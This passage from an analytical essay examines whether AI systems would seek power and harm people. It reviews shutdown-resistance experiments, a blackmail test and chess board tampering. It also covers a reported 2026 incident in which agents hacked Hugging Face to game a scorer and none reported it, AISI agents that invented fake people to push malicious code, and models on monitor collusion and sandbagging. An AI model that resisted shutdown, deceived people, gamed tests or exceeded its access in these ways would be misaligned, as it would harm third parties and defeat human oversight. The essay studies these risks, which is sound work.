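Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might have no use for human output, and says it would then have little reason to steal. It could still harm people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to be more careful, provided that agreeing on and enforcing the terms did not cost too much. He argues that greater harm would give people more reason to find a way to pay.

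This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument about pollution between neighbours. Suppose the AI's factory does 1,000 units of damage to people living downstream, and the AI could prevent it at a cost of 5. If those people paid the AI any amount between 5 and 1,000 to do so, both sides would be better off. In the cases Coase discussed, courts protected each neighbour's property, so the factory owner could get the money only by agreeing to a deal.

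People might desperately want a deal with a self-sufficient AI, but it is much harder to say what they could offer it. It does not need their labour, and their money is useful to it only if it wants something that people sell. It might want their land or minerals, but if it is strong enough it can take them. They could offer to stop interfering with it, which is worth something only while they can still interfere. They might also have something that is useful only with their cooperation, such as honest answers in a study of how people think. If preventing the damage took very little of the AI's resources, even a small benefit of this kind could be enough.

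A restraint that comes from the AI's own situation would avoid this difficulty. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might decide not to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs and might be unable to control them, the same problem people face with it. Salib has similarly argued that AIs may have reasons not to copy or rapidly improve themselves.

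Suppose an AI owns 20 units of resources and could send a helper to seize the 80 that belong to people. The AI ends up with 100 if the helper is loyal and nothing if the helper betrays it. It should send the helper unless the chance of betrayal is above 80 per cent. An AI that already owned 95 units and wanted the last five should hold back if the chance was above 5 per cent. Fear of betrayal would therefore protect people best when they held little compared with the AI.

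Thompson assumes that his AI can control any helpers it creates. Salib and Goldstein also think that copies with the same goal would act as a single agent if they could coordinate. An AI could reduce the risk of its helpers challenging it by using weak ones, or by moving slowly and watching them closely. In Gans's argument, the difficulty of making a loyal helper protects people for as long as it lasts, but an AI that wanted to expand would have a strong reason to work on that problem.

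## 2025–2026: what current AI systems do when human wishes stand in the way

No AI system can yet take over the world, so nobody can observe how one would treat people afterwards. But two premises of the argument can be tested on weaker systems. If survival and resources help with most goals, we should expect an AI with a task to sometimes seek them without being told to. And if its goal gives no weight to people, we should expect it to be willing to harm those who stand in its way. Researchers have looked for both behaviours since 2025, and in 2026 several tests went wrong in ways that provided more evidence.

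### Switching off an AI in the middle of a task

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls a study by Palisade Research the most comprehensive on whether AI systems resist shutdown. In the study, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems, which the models had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would shut it down. Schlatter's team counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

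Schlatter and colleagues had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no instruction to protect themselves. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2 per cent once the instruction took priority over all others.

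Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their behaviour, suspected that the models were simply confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. The team ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter test, counting the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
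|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the model should go ahead with its next request | 100% |
| The same, and the developers will then wipe the model and replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two sets of instructions. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions, when the shutdown message arrived only after they had submitted their answers. Gemini also seems to have treated the shutdown as possibly fake. In a third of the runs in which it did not comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning included the question of whether the message was part of the puzzle.

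These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct. A model that valued its own existence would have had more reason to resist when it learned that its developers would wipe it, and finishing the maths problems would not have made it more willing to stop. The results are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which does not assume such an instinct. Like Omohundro's chess robot, these models resisted only while they had a task to finish. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) likewise attributes this kind of behaviour to goal-directed work by systems that have tools and understand their situation.

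The results with clearer instructions also show that these models gave more weight to an explicit order than to finishing the task. If developers could always rely on that, they could tell an AI never to do anything they would object to if they fully understood it. It is much less certain that such a general rule would work as well as a specific one about shutdown, but developers who instead forbid each harmful shortcut separately will miss some.

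Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from Palisade's experiment. He argues that it was a single study of one task, that staying on would have done no significant harm, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. He is right that a model hurts no one when it overrides a request and answers a few more maths problems. His point about Grok 4 is less persuasive, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted shutdown about nine times in ten until someone told them not to.

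### Planted emails and ordinary office work

As Thorstad describes Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment (2025), Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

This experiment bears more directly on the second premise than the maths problems do, because the model used a person's private life against them. However, the experimenters had supplied both the threat to the model and the private information it used in response. The experiment shows that a model could use such information to counter a threat, but it is a poor guide to how often one would do so in a real office where nobody had planted the information.

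*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes a chess experiment close to Omohundro's original example. AI agents playing a much stronger chess program occasionally altered the board position in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play.

Other tests only ask a model what it would do. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, gives models written scenarios and has another model judge the replies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar judge to score each reply from 0 to 1 for aims that nobody requested, such as self-preservation, deception or acquiring resources. One of its prompts describes an AI that is helping to organise a climate conference and whose main goal is to have the greatest possible positive impact. Researchers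 can easily run such tests on many models, but a model that describes a plan has not tried to carry it out. A prompt that tells the model to maximise something also supplies the open-ended goal that the argument for resource-seeking depends on.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) made models administrators of a realistic computer system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and concealment. After correcting for errors in the automated scoring, they estimated rates between zero and about 5 per cent, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the test detected it every time, so it was not missing obvious cases.

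Azarm and Wei found that resistance to goal changes was more common than power-seeking, and they count it separately. Omohundro and Bostrom would count the two together, so by their definition the results are less reassuring than the 5 per cent figure alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued that establishing the case for convergence would take extensive evidence, and Dung then helped to collect some. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller and Dung, 2026) tested ten models on low-stakes tasks designed to make them less likely to suspect a test or play a role. The study varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the model, how clear its instructions were, and whether it had an honest way to finish. In 1,680 samples, the behaviour that convergence predicts was rare but appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases, and three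 tasks for 84.9 per cent.

If every capable agent had the same tendency to seek power, the cases should be spread more evenly between models. Their concentration in certain models supports Thorstad's view that training matters a great deal. The cases also cluster in three tasks, which is easier to reconcile with instrumental convergence, since it predicts power-seeking only where it would help the agent. For most everyday jobs, the easiest way for an agent to finish is to do what its user asked.

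### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack for METR and Redwood Research from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

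OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack software by using a particular flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete with that flaw, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found each other and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

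The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. They had already discovered how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check their method, and hoped to find clues about fooling it in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

Most of this fits the first premise. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and they pursued wider access and shared tools because these would help with many tasks. But some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the others would learn from the result. That is hard to reconcile with a general urge to survive, though it fits Bostrom's exception for an agent whose copies will carry on its work. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single experimental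 model.

The evidence on the second premise is more troubling. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One noted that it was going beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, reasoning that this would manipulate a real person. None of the agents alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

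The motive they identify is a desire for information the agents thought Hugging Face had, not ill will towards the company. The company's right to keep its systems private mattered too little to stop most of the agents.

The attack also bears on the hope, raised in the reply to Hanson, that AIs would report one another's plots. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, and none reported it. But nearly all were copies of the same model, and their training had apparently taught them to collaborate in some circumstances. AIs with different goals and rival owners might have more reason to report each other.

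Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. Outsiders often depend on companies in this way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

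### Fake identities in a British test

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its own hacking challenges had targeted real people and organisations. It had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. The following breakdown is calculated from totals in AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
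|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete the challenge.

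Nine runs out of 43 is not a reliable guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It could not tell to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

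Unclear instructions, which explained the shutdown experiment, explain only part of this behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and a mistake in some prompts led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI said both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had clear instructions about which method to use, and spent days trying to get round them. Clear wording was enough to make models accept shutdown during a short maths test, but not to restrain agents that had much longer to work and saw no permitted way to succeed.

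Anthropic found far fewer cases in its own hacking tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations. The prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so they had reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed too, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

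### How much weight the agents gave to people

These cases support the first premise for agents with difficult tasks. Several models sought access, information or more time without anyone suggesting it, for the reason Omohundro gave. Most runs showed no such behavior, which matters when estimating the danger of using today's systems. But a low rate among agents working alone can understate the danger if one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others, as it did on the message board.

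The second premise needs more qualification. An agent that refuses to join an attack, or vetoes an email because it would manipulate someone, seems to give human interests a weight *w* above zero. Christiano hoped that even a very small *w* would be enough to save people. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that hope, since most of the agents would have given up only a better chance of passing a test by respecting the company's property, and they still did not respect it. But breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than killing its staff, and an agent might do the first for a test score and refuse to do the second for anything.

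None of these experiments or incidents involved an agent that had lasting goals of its own and could operate without people. Users and testers set the tasks, which lasted days at most. The agents ran on computers that people maintained and could switch off. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of the first alarm, and Hugging Face shut out the agents still attacking it. The evidence therefore bears on whether AI systems seek power, but hardly at all on Thorstad's further question of whether they would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

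Better results on the same tests would not answer that question either, because an agent planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would also behave well in them until it no longer needed people.

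## November 2026: two models of what happens as AI stops depending on people

Tests cannot yet show how an AI would treat people once it stopped needing them, so two papers from November 2026 use mathematical models. Mohseni works out what bargain people and AI would reach as the AI's need for people shrinks. Lo and Zhao work out which AI systems would multiply fastest if people chose which ones to repair, with no bargaining in the model.

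### A bargain over a fixed stock of resources

Mohseni starts with one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials available. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where e is about 2.718 and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, which lets people reach the same welfare with a share of only 1/*s*. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before.

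The AI wants output, such as paperclips or proofs. Its capability, κ, is how much it could make with all the resources at full productivity. It reaches full productivity only if people get enough of them to keep human work and institutions going. Otherwise it keeps only a fraction of its productivity. This fraction, θ, is its independence, which ranges from 0, where the AI can make nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

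| | AI's output |
|---|---|
| People get the share that sustains their work | κ(1 − *x*) |
| People get less than that | κθ(1 − *x*) |

The AI's overall payoff is (1 − α) times its output plus α times people's welfare, where α is Mohseni's measure of alignment. An AI with α = 0 is indifferent. The parameter γ is the damage people could do to the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of κ.

Suppose the AI is indifferent. Without people, it would have all the resources and make κθ. With a deal that sustains human work, it makes κ(1 − *x*). It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, which means that people's share must be less than 1 − θ. That share must also be large enough to sustain their work, and larger than the share that restores their former welfare. All this is possible only if

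θ < 1 − (the larger of those two shares)

If people need a share of 0.1 to sustain their work and 0.2 to be as well off as before, the limit on θ is 0.8. When θ is 0.7, any share between 0.2 and 0.3 leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other, but when θ reaches 0.8, no share does.

The condition does not depend on capability, because κ multiplies the AI's output both with and without people. A brilliant AI therefore has as much reason to make a deal as a mediocre one if both need human electricians equally.

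Even when the AI doesn't depend on people, their ability to do damage can give it a reason to make a deal with them. Once θ reaches 1, the AI will accept a deal that restores people's former welfare only if γ is above 0.2, meaning that people can destroy more than a fifth of what it could make with all the resources. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, since the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

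He expects γ to fall as AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy 20 units of output, they threaten 40 per cent of what an AI with a κ of 50 could make, but only 2 per cent if κ is 1,000. This is right if the amount of damage is fixed. But an AI that loses a quarter of its chips loses roughly a quarter of its output, however much it makes with each chip. People's leverage would then decline only if a more capable AI also became better at protecting its chips. That seems likely, but it does not follow from higher output.

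### How a voluntary deal can leave people worse off

Two sides may not agree on a deal that benefits both, even when one is possible. The deal they reach depends on what each would get if talks failed, as it did for Ruth and Karl. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's solution in which one side can have more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient or acts faster.

Suppose that if talks failed, the AI would outbid people for land and energy, so they would lose half their former welfare. Suppose also that people could not damage the AI. With the same two shares as before, Mohseni's formulas give these results for an indifferent AI, with people's welfare shown as a percentage of its level before AI.

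| AI's independence (θ) | Equal bargaining power | AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 111% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 50% (no deal) | 50% (no deal) |

When θ is 0.7 and bargaining power is equal, people get about 17 per cent of the resources, although they need 20 per cent to be as well off as before. They accept because refusing would leave them half as well off as before. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives them only the 10 per cent that keeps them working, even if it would be helpless without them.

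Mohseni also tried about 16,000 combinations of parameter values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but an indifferent AI and people reached one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

If several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control such an input, and they stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI is indifferent. At a θ of 0.5, everyone else is better off than before AI only if α is at least 0.81. The gap arises because he assumes the majority bargain less well and lose more if talks fail. Still, the example shows how control over chips could protect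 the people who own them without protecting anyone else.

### Partners that stopped needing each other

Mohseni reports that mutualisms between species often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Until then, a species can discourage cheating by choosing another partner or withholding something the cheater needs, as legumes do with the bacteria in their roots.

Mitochondria, which supply energy inside plant and animal cells, may be an exception, but one that offers limited hope. They descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside larger cells for more than a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do their essential work. Domestic animals have also survived in an unequal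 partnership, on terms set by the people who breed them. If people survived that way, machines would keep them as people keep horses and dogs, as Butler imagined.

These examples show that unequal partnerships can last, and that the weaker partner has little say in them. They are less useful for predicting what people will do, because people, unlike a bacterium losing its genes, can see that they are giving up control and can decide not to automate the last chip factory.

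### How much an independent AI would have to care

If an AI does not need people and they cannot harm it, every bit of resources they keep reduces its output. It will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. Suppose it also has all the bargaining power. It gives people a little more as long as α times their gain in welfare is greater than (1 − α) times the output it gives up. At the share that restores their former welfare, an extra unit of resources raises welfare at a rate of *s*/e, while the AI gives up κ. People therefore end up better off than before only if

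α > κ ÷ (κ + *s*/e)

| AI's capability (κ) | α needed if *s* stays at 5 | α needed if *s* grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.35 |

The middle column illustrates Mohseni's best-known conclusion, that the AI would need nearly perfect alignment. This depends on the AI having what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that its use for an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to people's. If people become more productive just as quickly, as in the last column, the required degree of alignment stays the same.

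In that column he also answers the objection that AI will make the economy so rich that people's needs will take up hardly any of it. He agrees that growth can make people easier to satisfy, but says it gives an indifferent AI no reason to satisfy them. He also doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking, because there is a limit to how much technology can reduce the land, food and energy they use.

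Christiano thought that a very slight concern for people might be enough, which seems to contradict the middle column. The difference comes mostly from different assumptions about how much people need. If they need only one part in 2.2 billion of the resources, which was Yudkowsky's figure for Earth's share of sunlight, then *s* is 2.2 billion, and even with κ at 1,000 the formula requires an α of only about one in 800,000. Mohseni also warns that a particular value of α means little by itself, because it depends on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's welfare. His model is therefore compatible with Christiano's hope, but only if people's needs stay very small compared with the AI's use for resources.

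People may want more than food and comfort, however. If they also value being able to correct the AI, Mohseni shows that some alignment is necessary even when its goals are easily satisfied. Suppose people give control a weight of 0.3 and consumption 0.7, and the AI can expect 90 per cent of the success it wants. If people would use full control to correct it half the time, it needs an α of at least

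(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6

If they would correct it only a tenth of the time, 0.23 is enough. As with Clark's veto, an AI gives up more by accepting oversight when the oversight works better.

Mohseni accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wants elsewhere, but argues that an AI with insatiable goals would want people's resources too.

He gives a similar reply to people who rely on law. Once people have no leverage, someone else has to enforce the laws that protect them. If the enforcer is another AI, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. Building an AI to obey those laws would be a form of alignment.

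### A mother controlled by her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, reached a similar conclusion without a model. He doubts that people can keep a much cleverer AI submissive, and wants developers to give it something like a maternal instinct. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said at a conference in August 2025 (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

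Hinton says a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby does no work for her and cannot punish her. Its crying affects what she does because she cares, so the baby relies entirely on what Mohseni calls α.

A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself and delete its maternal instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports Hinton's answer. A mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good reply because it uses Omohundro's argument about why agents keep their goals, with caring for people as the goal. But it only explains why an AI that already cares about people would keep caring, and Hinton admits he does not know how developers could make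 an AI care.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, told Egan that this was the wrong framing. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Babies have very little agency, and a devoted AI mother might keep people healthy and entertained forever without letting them make an important decision. Mohseni's result about control applies because the AI would have to care about people's wish to correct it as well as their comfort.

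At a talk in Toronto described in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton also said that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue AIs. They would have to remain strong enough to do so, and the comparison with mothers is less encouraging on this point. Maternal care has lasted partly because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. People are not an AI's descendants, and an AI that neglected them would have more resources to copy itself.

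### Whether caring systems would lose out

Mohseni models this competition by assuming that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose caring variants leave people 20 per cent of their resources, while uncaring ones leave them nothing. The uncaring variants spread unless penalties take, on average, at least 20 per cent of their resources. If being caught costs a variant half its resources, monitors must catch more than 40 per cent of the uncaring variants for the caring ones to grow faster. A penalty can also be a developer retiring a model or customers abandoning it.

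Monitoring becomes less reliable if the monitors come from the same AI population. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of uncaring variants at first, but fewer as uncaring variants replace some of the monitors. With the same penalty, the caring variants recover if fewer than half the AIs are uncaring, but the uncaring ones take over if more than half are. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on such monitors, since none of the agents alerted a human.

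AIs that care about people may also each prefer that another AI provide the resources, if they all benefit when any one AI helps people. Those that give then grow more slowly. Mohseni shows that one well-aligned AI cannot protect people's share indefinitely if another AI with resources cares too little about people.

How quickly this happens depends on how many resources people use. If leaving people their share uses a billionth of an AI's resources, neglecting them gives the AI an advantage of only a billionth per period, and a tiny penalty for neglect would cancel it. Competition would be most dangerous early on, when people still use a large part of what the AIs want.

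### AI systems that people choose to repair

Lo and Zhao look for conditions in which competition would favour helping people. They consider lineages, which are families of AI copies that share training and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy can use everything it earns to make more copies, or give up a fraction *c* to provide a service to people. They call the second choice "aligned", a label that describes only the AI's behaviour, not its goals.

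The helpful lineage gains no advantage over others by benefiting humanity as a whole. If its work makes people richer and they run more AI as a result, lineages that contributed nothing gain just as much.

Copies of an AI that share software or a power supply may all fail together, so helping people can benefit a copy if people mostly restore the helpful ones. Suppose unhelpful copies double in number every cycle, while helpful ones multiply by 1.8. In one cycle out of 20, all the copies fail, and people restore every helpful one and no others. The table shows what becomes of one original copy after 19 normal cycles and one failure.

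| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Share that survives the failure | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×2 | 0% | 0 |
| 25% | ×1.95 | 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | ×1.9 | 50% | 99,000 |
| 100% | ×1.8 | 100% | 71,000 |

The lineage in which half the copies help ends up largest, although no copy has to plan this or want to help anyone.

Helping is worth less if people restore the wrong copies, or if a lineage can repair itself. Let *p* be the probability of a failure in each cycle, and *a* the probability that people restore a helpful copy, so that 1 − *a* is the probability that they restore an unhelpful one by mistake. Let *h* be the lineage's ability to restore its own copies, as a fraction of people's ability to do so. The share of helpful copies that grows fastest is

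*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. With *p* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1, it gives these results.

| How accurately people choose (*a*) | Ability to self-repair (*h*) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

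Helping therefore disappears well before the AI becomes fully independent. If failures happened in only one cycle in 50, helping would disappear once the lineage could restore itself about a fifth as well as people could.

AI could come to depend less on people in two ways. A lineage might put resources into repairing itself, and once that protects it more than helping people does, its help drops straight to zero. Or the number of AI copies might grow so large that people can restore only a small fraction of them, so each copy would rely more on whatever self-repair it has.

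People might also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check benefit anyway. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited habit and find that it dies out if everyone benefits equally. This is the least convincing part of the model, because governments can tax everyone to pay inspectors, so checking doesn't have to depend on an inherited habit. Free-riding could still be a problem between countries, since no authority can tax them all.

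Rewarding helpful systems during normal times can work better than waiting for a failure. If people choose which systems to reward with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth at least 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal earnings makes helping the best choice for every copy. People can offer such rewards only while they own things that AI systems need in order to multiply.

Harsher punishment is less reliable. In Lo and Zhao's example, humans misjudge a tenth of the systems they check, and can reduce the growth of any that seem unhelpful. Helpful systems grow fastest only if this penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If it is lower, openly unhelpful systems do better. If it is higher, mistaken punishment slows helpful systems so much that those which only appear helpful grow faster.

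### Why dependence prevents extinction but not decline

People may not thrive even if AI gives them some help. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as the amount of AI per person rises. Suppose a unit of self-directed activity does half as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good, and there is no limit to how strong these effects can become. People are then secure only if more than a third of AI activity is helpful. They are not secure in the fourth row from the bottom of the table above, where mistakes alone end all helping. The 18 per cent that remains helpful at 80 per cent accuracy would also be too little.

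If the AI cannot repair itself at all, a decline in human numbers eventually hurts it too. With fewer people left to restore it, each failure destroys more of the AI population. As the AI population shrinks, it does less harm, and people can recover. In one simulation, only 20 per cent of AI activity is helpful, but people need 32 per cent. The human population falls, the AI population collapses, people recover, and the AI population starts to grow again.

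The human population therefore never reaches zero in this version of the model, but it may not grow steadily, and people may not live well. The result also assumes that the decline is gradual and that a human population of any size can recover. In reality, a few thousand scattered survivors might be unable to rebuild a power grid or even sustain their own population. Because Lo and Zhao's AIs do not plan, the model also leaves out an attack that kills everyone before the AI notices the loss, and an AI that foresees the collapse and keeps only the workers it needs.

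If the AI can repair itself well enough to keep growing without people, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at different times. In 52 per cent of them, helpful activity rose above the level people needed within ten human generations, and human numbers then kept growing. Early failures could save people by slowing the growth of AI while there were still too few humans to make helping worthwhile.

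Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values at random, assuming no self-repair and no rewards. Enough AI activity was helpful in only 2.4 per cent of them. When they made failures more common, helping less demanding, choices more accurate and people's needs lower, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, particularly how often failures would happen, so neither figure is a forecast.

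### Testing the assumptions

In both models, an AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they can withhold something from that particular AI. Mohseni's suppliers lose their leverage when the AI can buy from someone else, and Lo and Zhao's repairers lose theirs when they cannot tell which systems help. But Mohseni compares people's welfare with what it was before AI, while Lo and Zhao count how many people there are.

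For the main results, Mohseni treats all AIs as one bargaining party, which makes people's position look worse than it might be while AI still needs them. If rival AIs compete to work with people, they bid people's share up to 1 − θ. When θ is 0.7, this raises people's welfare from 92 to 123 per cent of what it was before AI. When θ is 0.85, competition can raise it only to 83 per cent, because people no longer contribute enough for any AI to offer more. Copies of the same model might also bargain as one party instead of competing.

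Lo and Zhao's main results assume that copies act independently, so a lineage can insure itself by having some copies help while others do not. If every copy does the same thing, the lineage loses that insurance. With perfectly accurate choices and the values used above, it then stops helping once it can repair itself about 16 per cent as well as people can, instead of 53 per cent. The Hugging Face attack suggests that real copies may fall somewhere in between, because most of the agents joined in but a few copies of the same model refused.

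Mohseni assumes a fixed stock of resources, so every unit that people keep is a loss to the AI. If AIs can mine asteroids or build solar collectors in space, the total is not fixed. As Mohseni says, growth would not make an indifferent AI care about people, but it could greatly reduce how much leverage people need. Once the AI no longer depends on them at all, people need to be able to cause the AI a loss larger than the share of its output that would restore their welfare. If that share is a billionth, threatening slightly more than a billionth of the output would make an acceptable deal possible. The AI might still use its bargaining power to offer less, or find it easier to disarm people than to give them that share.

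The assumption that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable has the least support. Mohseni openly assumes this rather than deriving it. His condition for a mutually beneficial deal holds without the assumption, but the assumption matters for predicting when such deals will end. Cotra and Lee agree that AI may become very capable, yet their median forecasts for when it could manage without people are decades apart, mainly because they disagree about robots and factories. Mohseni notes that AI's dependence on people might never end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

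He therefore recommends measuring how much of the AI supply chain still needs people, as well as how capable AI systems are. He also shows why capability tests could fail when people most need them. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI that wanted to continue its work would have a reason to perform badly on purpose. People could not then tell from a poor result whether the AI was weak or hiding its strength. An AI would find it harder to conceal how many mines, chip factories and power stations could run without human workers.
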